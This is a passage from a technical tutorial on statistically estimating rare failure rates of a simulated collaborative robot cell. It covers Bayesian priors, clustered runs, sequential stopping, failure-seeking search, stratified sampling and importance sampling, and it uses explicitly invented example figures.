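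The choice of prior matters a great deal when k is 0, because the numerator of the posterior mean is then just a. For the 2,937 clean ordinary runs, the uniform prior gives a mean of 0.034% and the Jeffreys prior gives half that. More informative priors can also disagree, even when their means are almost equal. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) illustrates its method with Beta(2, 20000), Beta(1, 10000) and Beta(0.1, 1000), which all have a mean of about 100 failures per million. After 2,937 clean runs, the posterior means are 87, 77 and 25 per million. The lowest is less than a third of the highest because the priors have different shapes, and engineers usually choose the shape for mathematical convenience.

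### Assuming only part of a prior

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid that arbitrary choice. The engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that θ is below our design goal". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for self-driving cars. Let g be the design goal, c the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p the looser limit that the engineers want to demonstrate. After n clean runs, the worst prior puts all its weight on two values. If the system meets the goal, it only just meets it, so θ = g. If it misses the goal, it is only just worse than the limit, so θ is barely above p and clean runs are as easy to explain as they can be for an unacceptable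 system. The confidence that θ is below p is then

c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues set the limit at the death rate of human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal at one hundredth of that. The table shows how many clean miles they needed for 95% confidence. It also shows the same calculation for ordinary cycles in the invented cell, with a limit of 0.1% and a goal of 0.01%.

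| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death | Clean ordinary runs, invented cell |
|---|---|---|
| No prior (classical bound) | 275 million | about 3,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | about 830 |
| 10% | 476 million | about 5,700 |

A strong prior reduces the testing needed to about a quarter, and a weak one nearly doubles it. No number of clean runs can support a limit tighter than the goal g, because the engineers have stated no belief about values below it.

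Failures change which prior is the worst case. A very safe system would almost never fail, so one failure is strong evidence that the system is not very safe. The worst prior therefore makes the good system as close to perfect as the stated beliefs allow. After 43 deaths, the analysis by Zhao, Salako and colleagues requires 79 billion miles to support a limit 20% below the human rate, while the classical method requires 5 billion.

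The worst prior also depends on the claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst prior for the claim that the software will survive its next m uses without failing. It differs from the worst prior for an upper limit on θ. Engineers who reuse the worst prior for one claim to support another will get an overly optimistic answer, so describing a prior as conservative means little without naming the claim.

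The level of detail in the log can affect the assessor's confidence. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Their assessor believes that the total failure probability can't be below some tiny value, but has no such minimum for each type of failure. If the log shows one failure and its type, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there, however many failure-free uses follow. The assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that never fails in that way, so in the worst case the failure rules out a good monitor. If the log omits the type, confidence recovers after a finite number of failure-free uses. The less detailed log therefore gives the more favourable result, even though the method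 is meant to be conservative. Confidence doesn't stay at zero if the assessor can justify a small minimum for each type, which is a good reason to record the type.

### Why testing alone can't establish extremely low rates

Some systems need failure probabilities far below anything in the invented cell. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Their argument applies to any system tested for t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of surviving another t hours is

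t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. So 1,000 hours without a failure support only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free, and the same chance for a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, convert a billion hours to about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies tested in parallel.

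Prior knowledge can make up for too little testing only if it is already very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers who want a median of a million hours to the next failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe the median is a million hours before they start. A good record with earlier products justifies much less confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next product a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its requirement.

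*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes two opposing responses to the argument. Some engineers concluded that probabilities are useless for design faults and that certifiers should demand better practices without numbers. Others used the argument to defend existing certification, saying that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ anyway. Littlewood and Strigini reject both conclusions, because comparing practices means asking how often each lets a dangerous system through, which is a question about probability. They also deny having set a numerical limit on what testing can establish, although people often cite them for a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can carry out.

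Cheap computing has moved that limit a long way. Thumm and colleagues' 265 billion simulated placements would not have been feasible in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini expect doubts about the test equipment and the detector to become more important as the statistical doubt shrinks. If there is a 1% chance that a bug in the invented cell's detector hides every risk event, a trillion clean runs can't raise the engineers' confidence above 99%.

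Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way around the remaining gap, at least for conventional software. If careful design and analysis justify 95% confidence that a system has no faults, conservative Bayesian inference lets n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more. The owners also don't need evidence for a billion hours on the first day. A small fleet might accumulate 100,000 hours in its first year, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would cover, and each failure-free year then supports a prediction for the next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety, objects that this exposes early users to greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but consider the risk tolerable if the prior confidence is sound.

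That condition is hard to meet for learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby think it infeasible to understand a trained network well enough to justify such confidence, and would rather surround it with simpler parts that engineers can verify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues also expect strong priors to come from conventional safety systems. In the invented cell, verifying the conventional controller would do little to justify confidence about hands the network misses. A light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when something crosses them, would do more because it doesn't use the network.

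### Runs that share a scene

Engineers can also break independence by accident when they reuse scenes. Building a simulated scene, with its furniture, parts and movements, takes much longer than running it again with a new seed. Suppose the invented cell's engineers get their 3,000 runs by building 300 scenes and running each with ten seeds. Runs in the same scene tend to share an outcome because, for example, a badly placed box hides the hand every time.

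Let ρ be the correlation between two runs in the same scene and m the number of runs per scene. The variance of the total count includes the variance of each run and a covariance for every pair that shares a scene. Adding these up multiplies the variance of k/n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

a factor that statisticians call the design effect. With ρ = 0.3 and m = 10, it is 3.7, so the 3,000 runs carry as much information as 3,000/3.7, or about 811, independent ones. If they contain five failures, the estimate is still 0.17%. Dividing both the failures and the runs by 3.7 before calculating the exact interval gives a rough range of 0.01% to 0.76%, instead of 0.05% to 0.39%.

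Adding seeds soon stops helping, because the effective number of runs approaches a limit of 300/0.3, or 1,000, as m grows. The best use of 3,000 runs is 3,000 scenes with one seed each. When scenes are expensive, the most efficient number of seeds per scene is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ), where C is the cost of building a scene divided by the cost of a run. If a scene costs as much as 20 runs, the formula gives about seven seeds per scene.

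Engineers who don't know ρ can use clustered standard errors, which account for clustering using the data themselves. The calculation adds up the runs' deviations from the overall average within each scene, squares each scene's total and sums the squares. If the five failures fall in five different scenes, the clustered standard error is 0.074 percentage points, about the same as the ordinary formula gives. If all five fall in one scene, it is 0.166 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself. This matches the 1/√k rule with k equal to one, since only one scene had failures. With so few failing scenes, the clustered standard error is itself too uncertain to use for a normal interval.

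The same problem affects tests of language models when developers ask each question several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the ordinary ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing such tests. If the standard error is three times as large, the effective number of runs is a ninth of the actual number.

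A hierarchical model gives each scene its own failure probability, drawn from a distribution that the model estimates along with the average. If that distribution is Beta(α, β), the correlation ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1). An average of 0.17% with ρ = 0.3 implies that the failure probability is close to zero in almost every scene and high in a few. Five failures in 300 scenes of ten runs would then typically come from about two scenes. The engineers can look at those two and ask how often such a layout occurs in the factory, which they would have no reason to ask if they had only the pooled count. With so few failures, however, the prior on ρ strongly affects the result, so the engineers should try several priors.

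### Simulators that don't repeat themselves

Repeating a run with the same conditions and seed should give the same result, but small differences in the timing of parallel programs or the order of arithmetic can turn a near miss into a breach. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and *evalci* notes that results from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

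This variation doesn't bias a random sample, because it only adds another source of chance to each run, and k/n averages over it. But the estimate will be too low if engineers repeat only the failures and discard those that don't recur. Suppose some settings of the cell fail half the time. Repeating each of these failures once and keeping only those that recur removes about half of them from the count, while the equally risky runs that happened to pass are never added. The engineers should keep the first result of every run and use repeats only for diagnosis. A repeat also belongs to the same cluster as the original run, so counting it as a new independent trial would make the interval too narrow.

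### When more clean runs reduce confidence

Salako and Zhao ask what happens when assessors are only fairly sure that their tests are independent. Their model adds one parameter, λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous test failed. The tests are independent if λ equals θ, the probability that any one test fails. If λ is 1, every test repeats the outcome of the first, so the chance of n tests without a failure is 1 − θ however large n is. A system with a failure probability just above 10⁻⁴ would then have an almost 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

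In the paper's main example, the assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and 5% to negative correlation. The worst-case confidence that θ is below 10⁻⁴ at first rises with each clean test, almost as fast as under independence, then levels off and eventually falls towards zero. The confidence falls because a long clean record is unlikely if the tests are independent and θ is above 10⁻⁴, but likely if all the tests are effectively the same test. The 5% allowed for negative correlation has no visible effect.

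The fall towards zero is not a reason to stop testing early, because it depends on a worst case that allows perfectly correlated tests but rules out a system with no faults. Salako and Zhao report that, in preliminary results, giving some prior probability to a fault-free system brings the answers much closer to those for independent tests. Engineers can also remove much of the correlation by drawing a new scene for every run, though a broken detector or a simulated person who never reaches quickly would still affect every run. After a very long clean record, the engineers would learn more from planting a known risk event, to see whether the detector finds it, than from another million runs.

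### When to stop

Vehicle testers often stop once their scenarios have covered a set share of the possible combinations of conditions. Zhao and colleagues object that coverage shows which conditions have been tested but doesn't measure the remaining risk. They list when to stop scenario testing as an open question.

Stopping because the results look good creates a different problem, which is that a component that doesn't meet the standard becomes more likely to pass. Suppose the invented cell's engineers want to show with 95% confidence that θ is below 0.1%. They plan 3,000 runs and will pass the cell if none fails, but one does. Since 4,750 runs with one failure would also have met the standard, they continue. After a second failure they extend the test to 6,300 runs, and so on. If θ is exactly 0.1%, the cell would have a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests if the engineers had planned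 only that test. With up to four extensions, its chance of passing is about 12%, and with no limit it would eventually pass.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. Five looks at 1% each keep the total risk at or below 5%, but the first look then needs about 4,600 clean runs instead of 3,000.

Sequential methods allow a decision after any run. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, compares an unacceptable failure rate with a good one, for instance 0.1% with 0.02%. The engineers divide the probability of the results so far under the good rate by their probability under the unacceptable rate, and keep the logarithm of this ratio as a running score. Each clean run adds 0.0008, and each failure subtracts 1.61. They accept the cell if the score reaches 2.94, which is the logarithm of 19, and reject it if the score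 falls to −2.94. A cell with no failures passes after about 3,680 runs, each failure adds about 2,010 to that number, and two failures in the first 340 or so runs end the test with a rejection. If the unacceptable rate is the true one, the ratio has an average of 1 at every step, so the chance that it ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19, however often the engineers check it.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to an interval. It averages the ratio over many possible rates, using weights that the engineers choose before the first run, and gives an interval that holds at every sample size simultaneously. For the pilot's five failures in 3,000 runs, with Beta(1, 1000) as the weights, the 95% interval is 0.03% to 0.48%. This is about a third wider than the fixed-size interval of 0.05% to 0.39%, because it allows the engineers to stop at any time.

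A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, because the likelihood is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ whatever the rule. But its accuracy depends on the prior, and engineers who stop at the first favourable result will stop soonest when their prior was too optimistic.

Engineers who want a given precision can instead plan to stop at a set number of failures. Running until the hundredth failure gives a relative error of about 10% whatever the value of θ, but the number of runs needed isn't known in advance. The last run is then always a failure, so the unbiased estimate is (k − 1)/(n − 1). If the pilot's engineers had planned to stop at the fifth failure and reached it on run 3,000, their estimate would be 0.13% instead of 0.17%.

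## When a search for failures chose the runs

A random sample contains few failures to learn from. In the pilot of the invented robot cell, 3,000 runs produced five failures. Engineers who want to see how a system fails therefore often let an optimiser choose the runs. The optimiser tries some settings, scores the results and uses the scores to decide what to try next. It may find hundreds of failures in a thousand runs, but the campaign failure share then depends as much on the optimiser as on the robot.

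### How an optimiser steers the runs

An optimiser works best with a score that changes gradually, because a pass or fail result doesn't show which passing runs came closest to failing. For a robot arm working near a person, a natural score is the smallest distance between them during the run. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) proposes minimising that distance by searching over domain features such as light level and the speed of the person's movements.

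Search methods differ in how they use the scores. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of settings, drops the safest ones, and mixes and slightly alters the rest to make the next generation. An evolutionary strategy relies mostly on random changes and often adjusts their size. Simulated annealing alters one setting at a time and sometimes accepts a safer one, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. All three tend to concentrate runs around conditions where earlier runs went badly. A robot that fails only in a small range of conditions can therefore fail in 90% of runs once the search has found that range.

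The optimiser can also control the simulated person directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested a mobile factory robot using a program that learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The program chose a worker's walking speed and turning rate at every step. While the robot was moving, the program earned up to 1 point per step when the worker was close to it, and a collision was worth 100 to 200 points. One version received points at every step, and the other received only the highest score of each walk. The first caused more collisions than random walking in 19 of 27 comparisons, and the second did so in 24. The robot was the same for both versions, so the difference came from the reward formula.

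The random walks in that experiment don't give a failure probability either, because real workers move differently. The simulation drew speeds and turns evenly from the permitted range, and the team had to stop the simulated worker from walking into walls. The choice of range and coordinates matters even when no optimiser is involved. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) shows this for robots whose instrument must pivot around a fixed point, as in keyhole surgery. The study drew 18,412 random tests in ordinary spatial coordinates and as many in coordinates adapted to the task. The first set produced 943 failures and the second 624.

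Engineers can correct for a biased choice of runs if they know the probability with which the program chose each setting. They can rarely get that probability from an optimiser, because each choice depends on the results of earlier runs and some settings may have had no chance of being chosen. Importance sampling avoids the problem by drawing runs from a distribution that the engineers know.

### More failures, but fewer kinds

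The most relevant comparison for the robot cell comes from Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*. They simulated a collaborative robot arm with a learned vision component and compared a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary strategy and simulated annealing with random search. The searches measured danger by the minimum distance between person and arm and by their relative speed. Felderer, in *Risk-driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments*, reports that the experiment consisted of 20 searches of 400 runs for each algorithm configuration.

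All three optimisers found more failures than random search, and the genetic algorithm generally found the most. Adigun and colleagues grouped the failed runs with DBSCAN, which forms clusters where points are densely packed. The genetic algorithm's failures formed fewer clusters than those of the other two optimisers, so it did worse on this measure. They conclude that choosing a testing strategy by its number of failures alone "may be misleading".

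To check whether the clusters were meaningful, the team used LIME, a method that explains a single result by fitting a simple model around it and ranking the features by influence. They then measured the number of edits needed to turn one failure's ranking into another's, scaled from 0 to 1. The median distance was about 0.25 within clusters and 0.65 between them, so failures in different clusters tended to have different explanations. The check is only partly independent, since runs with similar settings are likely to get similar explanations anyway.

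The study also ranked the domain features. Robot speed mattered most, followed by the person's speed and the waiting times of both, while the three lighting features mattered less. Felderer infers that the vision component is fairly robust to changes in lighting. That is reasonable for the light levels in the experiment, but the ranking depends on the conditions the searches covered. If few of those runs had been very dark, light would have ranked as unimportant even for a network that fails in every dark run.

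Other work is mixed on whether optimisers lose variety. In the surgical-type study, all 943 failures followed a single pattern, while the 624 included six. *DreamTest* (2026), which uses a learned model of the simulator to choose tests, found that its genetic search on a simulated small car tended to stay in one region, where small changes kept reproducing the same crash. *Dynasto* (2026) grouped roughly 200 distinct failures of each driving system into about 12 patterns. The genetic algorithm found slightly more patterns than random search, but the difference could have been due to chance.

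By contrast, *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024) reports that a genetic algorithm revealed 50% more failures than random search in one task and 26% more in another, with more varied tests. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into nine types, and their more successful program found more types than random walking in four set-ups and fewer in only one. These studies measure variety differently, some by the distance between test settings and others by the number of clusters or types, so their results don't directly contradict one another. Engineers can't assume that an optimiser will explore widely or that it won't.

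The number of clusters still doesn't measure the probability of failure. For example, twelve patterns that each occur once in a century are less dangerous than one that occurs every week.

### A wide danger zone can be a rare one

Camilli and colleagues suggest a way to estimate a likelihood from the search. Their method keeps updating a distribution over the feature values, giving more weight to values likely to bring the arm close to the person. The densest part of this distribution gives a credible interval of important values for each feature, such as a range of speeds. They write, "Loosely, the larger the intervals the higher the likelihood of risks", and propose basing the estimated probability on the size of the intervals.

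An invented counterexample shows the difficulty. In the paper's example, the person can move at 0 to 2 metres a second. Suppose that robot A fails whenever the person moves faster than 1.2 metres a second, which people at the bench do in 0.1% of cycles. Robot B fails only when the person moves at 0.50 to 0.55 metres a second, because parts on a nearby conveyor move at that speed and the network mistakes the hand for a part. People move at that speed in 10% of cycles.

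| | Width of the danger zone | Share of cycles inside it | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.80 m/s | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Robot B | 0.05 m/s | 10% | 10% |

Robot A's interval is 16 times as wide, and robot B is 100 times as likely to fail.

Width also depends on the units. The range from 10 to 100 lux is a hundredth as wide as the range from 1,000 to 10,000 lux, but the two are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to how eyes respond to light. If a program keeps closing in on the single worst speed, the interval it reports will also keep narrowing as the search continues, even though the robot hasn't changed.

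The rule about widths would work if every value of the feature were equally common in real use and the robot failed equally often throughout the interval. Otherwise, engineers have to replace the width with the interval's probability under the operational profile, multiply that by the conditional failure probability inside the interval, and add the probability that a failure occurs outside it. The risk model of Camilli and colleagues already includes the main input for this calculation, which is the probability distributions for the features. They offer the rule as a rough idea in a short vision paper, and I don't think their wider approach depends on it.

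### What a decision-tree leaf estimates

The same group's 2022 proposal for the RiskML loop takes likelihoods from a decision tree instead. The tree splits the labelled runs by one feature at a time, each time at the threshold that best separates failures from successes. Each final group, or leaf, corresponds to a rule such as "hand partly hidden and reach faster than 1.2 metres a second". The proposal uses the share of failed runs in a leaf as the likelihood of failure when that leaf's rule applies.

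This is better than counting widths, because a leaf at least contains outcomes. Suppose the invented cell's search made 400 runs with a partly hidden hand and 80 failed. A tree splits them by reaching speed:

- **Fast reaches:** 76 of 160 runs failed, or 47.5%.
- **Slower reaches:** 4 of 240 runs failed, or 1.7%.

The search chose fast reaches in 40% of these runs. If people in the factory make them in only 4% of cycles with a hidden hand, weighting the leaves by real use gives (0.04 × 0.475) + (0.96 × 0.017), or about 3.5%, compared with a raw share of 20%. The tree let the engineers remove most of the search's bias, but only because they also knew how common fast reaches are.

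The bias inside each leaf remains. The optimiser may have chosen the fastest of the fast reaches and the most awkward angles, so 47.5% estimates the chance of failure for the search's mixture of fast reaches, which may differ from the mixture people produce.

The shares would also be unreliable for randomly chosen runs, because the tree uses the outcomes to set its thresholds and so tends to select groups that look unusually bad or good by luck. If 50 candidate groups of 20 runs each all have a true failure probability of 10%, there is an 89% chance that at least one group contains five or more failures (a share of 25% or higher), and about six groups will contain none. A tree that selects these extreme groups will label some conditions dangerous and others safe where the features make no difference, and the false safe labels are the greater worry.

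Fresh runs solve both problems. The engineers keep the tree's rules fixed, draw new settings from the operational profile within each leaf, and count the failures again. To draw settings within a leaf, they can draw from the whole profile and throw away any setting outside the leaf before simulating it. A dark setting turns up only once in a thousand draws, but a draw takes almost no time compared with a simulation.

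### Estimating the invented cell's failure probability

The same approach works for the cell's three original groups. The engineers search for failures in the early version of the network from the pilot, then make fresh random runs within each group. All the figures are invented.

| Conditions | Share of real cycles | Failed search runs | Contribution to θ from the search | Failed fresh runs | Contribution to θ from fresh runs |
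|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.1% | 360 of 400 | 0.09% | 170 of 200 | 0.085% |
| Hand partly hidden | 2% | 80 of 400 | 0.40% | 60 of 2,000 | 0.060% |
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 0 of 200 | 0% | 2 of 10,000 | 0.020% |
| All | | 440 of 1,000 | 0.49% | 232 of 12,200 | 0.165% |

In the search's campaign, 44% of runs failed. Weighting the three groups by the profile lowers this to 0.49%. The weighting corrects for how the search divided its runs between groups, but not for how it chose runs within each group.

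With fresh runs, the dark group's failure rate falls only from 90% to 85%, because nearly every dark setting fails and the optimiser could do little to raise the rate. The hidden-hand group's rate falls from 20% to 3%. Based on the search results, hidden hands would account for 82% of the danger, and the engineers would probably buy a second camera. In the fresh runs, darkness is the largest source of danger, accounting for about half the total.

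The engineers can learn even less about ordinary cycles from the search. If the 200 clean runs had been a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for that group would be about 1.5%. Ordinary cycles are so common that this would allow θ to be up to 1.5 percentage points higher than the estimate of 0.49%. Even that bound isn't justified, because the runs weren't a random sample and the optimiser may have chosen all 200 from a narrow range of conditions where the component doesn't fail. In the fresh runs, there were two failures in 10,000.

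The calculation from fresh runs is a stratified estimate, after the statisticians' word for groups, strata. Let wᵢ be the share of real use in group i, and let kᵢ of the nᵢ fresh runs in that group fail. The estimate is

θ̂ = Σ wᵢ kᵢ/nᵢ

The runs within a group are a random sample from the profile, so kᵢ/nᵢ equals that group's conditional failure probability pᵢ on average. The weighted sum therefore equals θ on average, however many runs the groups get, as long as each gets at least one.

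Each kᵢ/nᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. Multiplying an estimate by wᵢ multiplies its variance by wᵢ², and the variances of independent groups add up, so

Var(θ̂) = Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

For the cell, the three terms are 0.06, 0.58 and 1.92, all times 10⁻⁸. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.00016 (0.016 percentage points), which is a tenth of the estimate. A single random sample from the whole profile would need about 64,000 runs to be as precise, over five times as many, because it leaves the number of dark and hidden-hand runs to chance.

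The rough 95% interval is 0.13% to 0.20%. Its upper end is a little too low, because it treats the count of ordinary failures, which was only two, as normally distributed. The exact interval for 2 failures in 10,000 runs reaches 0.072%, and using that figure for the ordinary group alone would raise θ to 0.22%. The pilot's estimate of 0.17% agrees well with the new one, but its interval was wider, from 0.05% to 0.39%.

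### How to divide the runs between groups

Ordinary cycles contribute only 12% of the cell's failure probability but 75% of the variance, even though they received 10,000 of the 12,200 runs. Most of the runs should go to these cycles because they are so common in real use. This may seem odd to engineers used to searching for failures, since ordinary cycles fail least often.

The variance formula gives the best division. Write σᵢ for √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), the standard deviation of a single outcome in group i. One more run in that group reduces the variance by about wᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a run there helps, so the best division makes the reductions equal. That happens when

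nᵢ is proportional to wᵢσᵢ

Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934. For the cell's 12,200 runs, it gives about 250 dark runs, 2,360 with a hidden hand and 9,590 ordinary ones. The engineers' round numbers were close enough that the rule would hardly improve the standard error. Splitting the runs as the search did, with 40% in each of the dangerous groups and 20% in the ordinary one, would raise the standard error to 0.028 percentage points. If runs take longer to simulate in some groups than in others, the engineers should divide each group's wᵢσᵢ by the square root of its average simulation time per run.

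The rule requires rough values of pᵢ in advance, and it is risky to take them from a search. The search found no ordinary failures, so σ for that group would be zero and the rule would give it no runs. The estimate would then omit ordinary failures, and its standard error would be smaller as a result. A group in which the search found no failures should enter the calculation with a plausible rate above zero, and engineers can update how runs are divided among the groups after a first batch of random runs.

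The best way to divide the runs also depends on the question. If the engineers only want to choose between lamps and a second camera, they need precise figures for dark and hidden-hand cycles and can simulate fewer ordinary ones.

### When the profile changes

The standard error of 0.016 percentage points covers only chance variation in the runs. It takes the shares of 0.1%, 2% and 97.9% as known. Suppose a cheaper type of lamp raises the share of dark cycles from 0.1% to 1%, with ordinary cycles making up the difference. The engineers don't have to repeat any runs:

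θ = (0.01 × 0.85) + (0.02 × 0.03) + (0.97 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.0093

With the same robot and network, the failure probability rises by a factor of 5.6, from 0.165% to 0.93%. This is far above the earlier interval of 0.13% to 0.20%.

θ changes most when use shifts between groups whose failure probabilities differ most. Moving one percentage point of use from ordinary to dark cycles adds 0.85 percentage points to θ, while moving it from ordinary to hidden-hand cycles adds only 0.03. If the risk model's limit is 0.2%, the cell exceeds it once the dark share reaches about 0.14%. If a broken lamp stays broken for a whole shift, one additional dark shift in 2,400 is enough to reach that share.

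It is hard to measure how often a rare condition occurs this precisely from a factory log. If the engineers estimated the profile from 10,000 independently observed cycles, ten of them dark, uncertainty in the shares would add a standard error of about 0.027 percentage points, more than all the simulated runs add. The combined standard error would be about 0.032 points. The true uncertainty would be larger if the ten dark cycles all came from one failed lamp. With the profile this uncertain, more simulation would do little to improve the estimate, and the engineers would do better to collect lamp records from other workshops.

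Reweighting also assumes that conditions within each group stay the same. The 85% figure applies to the mix of dark conditions in the old profile. If the new lamps fade to 80 lux where the old ones went out completely, dark cycles may become more common but less dangerous, and the engineers need new runs in that group.

### When search is the better tool

Searching for failures is still useful for testing whether and how a system can fail, though not how often. One failure is enough to show that the system does not meet a requirement that such a failure never happen. Engineers can then examine that run, repair the cause and add the conditions to the risk model as a hazard. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this debug testing, which aims to find and remove faults, from acceptance testing, which measures how reliable the system already is. Acceptance testing depends on the operational profile,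 which debug testing usually ignores.

They use a simple model, adapted from earlier work on software, to ask which kind of testing makes a vehicle safer after repairs. Suppose that one fault causes all the failures and has probability q per random run. After t random runs, the chance that nobody has found it is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure probability after testing and repair is

q(1 − q)ᵗ

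If each directed run instead has a chance d of revealing the fault, the expected failure rate left after t runs is q(1 − d)ᵗ. Directed testing is better exactly when d is greater than q. With q at 1 in 10,000, a thousand random runs leave the fault in place 90% of the time, while a thousand directed runs with a 1% chance each would almost certainly find it.

Spreading tests evenly over groups of conditions finds a fault sooner than random sampling does if the fault lies in a group that is rare in real use, because the even division gives that group more tests. If the fault lies in a common group, the even division wastes runs on other groups.

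Suppose another version of the invented cell's network has two faults. One causes the risk event in 10% of dark cycles and the other in 0.1% of ordinary cycles. The engineers have 1,000 runs and choose settings at random within each group.

| | Equal runs in each group | Random sample from the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the dark fault | almost 100% | 10% |
| Chance of finding the ordinary fault | 28% | 62% |
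| Average number of faults found | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Average reduction in risk events per million cycles | about 380 | about 620 |

The equal division finds nearly twice as many faults but removes much less danger, because the ordinary fault causes about ten times as many risk events in real use. To show why such cases matter, Zhao and colleagues cite Edward Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults in large IBM software systems were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a thousand of them prevents as many failures as removing one five-year bug.

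An optimiser that also steers well within the ordinary group might do better than the results in both columns, so the table doesn't show that random sampling is better in general. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) reached a similarly conditional answer for software. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, they found that dividing a program's inputs into groups and testing each one is of little value compared with random sampling, unless the groups are narrow, reflect where engineers expect failures, and have a good chance of containing some. A search can help define such groups, and a decision tree trained on its results can set their boundaries.

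The model of repairs assumes that a repair removes the fault completely and adds no new one, which is optimistic for learned components. Engineers usually repair a vision network by retraining it on the images it got wrong, and this can change its output on every other image too. The failures that the search found are useful regression tests for the retrained network, but passing them shows only that it now handles those cases. The count for θ restarts after retraining, as after any repair, and the new random runs have to include the ordinary cycles that the old network handled well.

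## Failures too rare to appear in ordinary sampling

Ordinary random sampling takes ten times as many runs when failures are ten times rarer, because the number needed is proportional to 1/θ. Suppose a later version of the invented robot cell, with backup lamps and a retrained network, has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 10 million runs. At ten seconds a run, one computer would need more than three years.

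Stratified estimation helps only if failures are common in some group that the engineers can name. In this cell, failures may depend on a combination of light, speed and angle that no simple grouping captures. Engineers can instead sample dangerous settings more often and weight the results to correct for it. They can also approach the failure in stages, or extrapolate from runs that nearly failed.

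### Weighting the runs

Importance sampling draws the runs from a distribution s(x) that the engineers choose, instead of from the operational profile Op(x). Multiplying and dividing by s(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx = ∫ I(x) w(x) s(x) dx, with w(x) = Op(x)/s(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight of a setting, which is how much more or less likely it is in real use than in the campaign. If dark cycles make up 0.1% of real use and half of the campaign, each dark run has a weight of 0.002, and 500 dark failures count as one. The second integral is the average of I(x)w(x) over runs drawn from s(x), so the estimate is

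θ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

This equals θ on average, provided that s(x) gives some probability to every setting in which the system can fail. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, give its variance as

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) [ ∫ I(x) Op(x)²/s(x) dx − θ² ]

The variance is zero if s(x) = I(x)Op(x)/θ, which is the operational profile restricted to the failures. Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly θ, so a single run would be enough to find θ. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing θ, but a campaign should aim for it by sampling mostly failures, in the proportions in which they occur in real use.

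In a textbook example, each run is a draw from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a failure is any value above 4. The true probability of failure is about 3.2 in 100,000, so ordinary sampling needs 3.2 million draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

If the draws come instead from a normal distribution centred at 4, about half of them exceed 4. Dividing the original density by the new one gives the weight w(x) = e^(8 − 4x), which is about 1/3,000 for a draw of 4 and 1/160,000 for a draw of 5. The integral in the variance formula equals e¹⁶ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, and this product is about 5.5θ². Subtracting θ² gives a single draw a variance of about 4.5θ², or a relative variance of 4.5, so a relative error of 10% takes about 4.5/0.1² = 450 draws.

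The choice of centre matters a great deal:

| Centre of the sampling distribution | Share of draws above 4 | Draws needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary sampling) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,200 |
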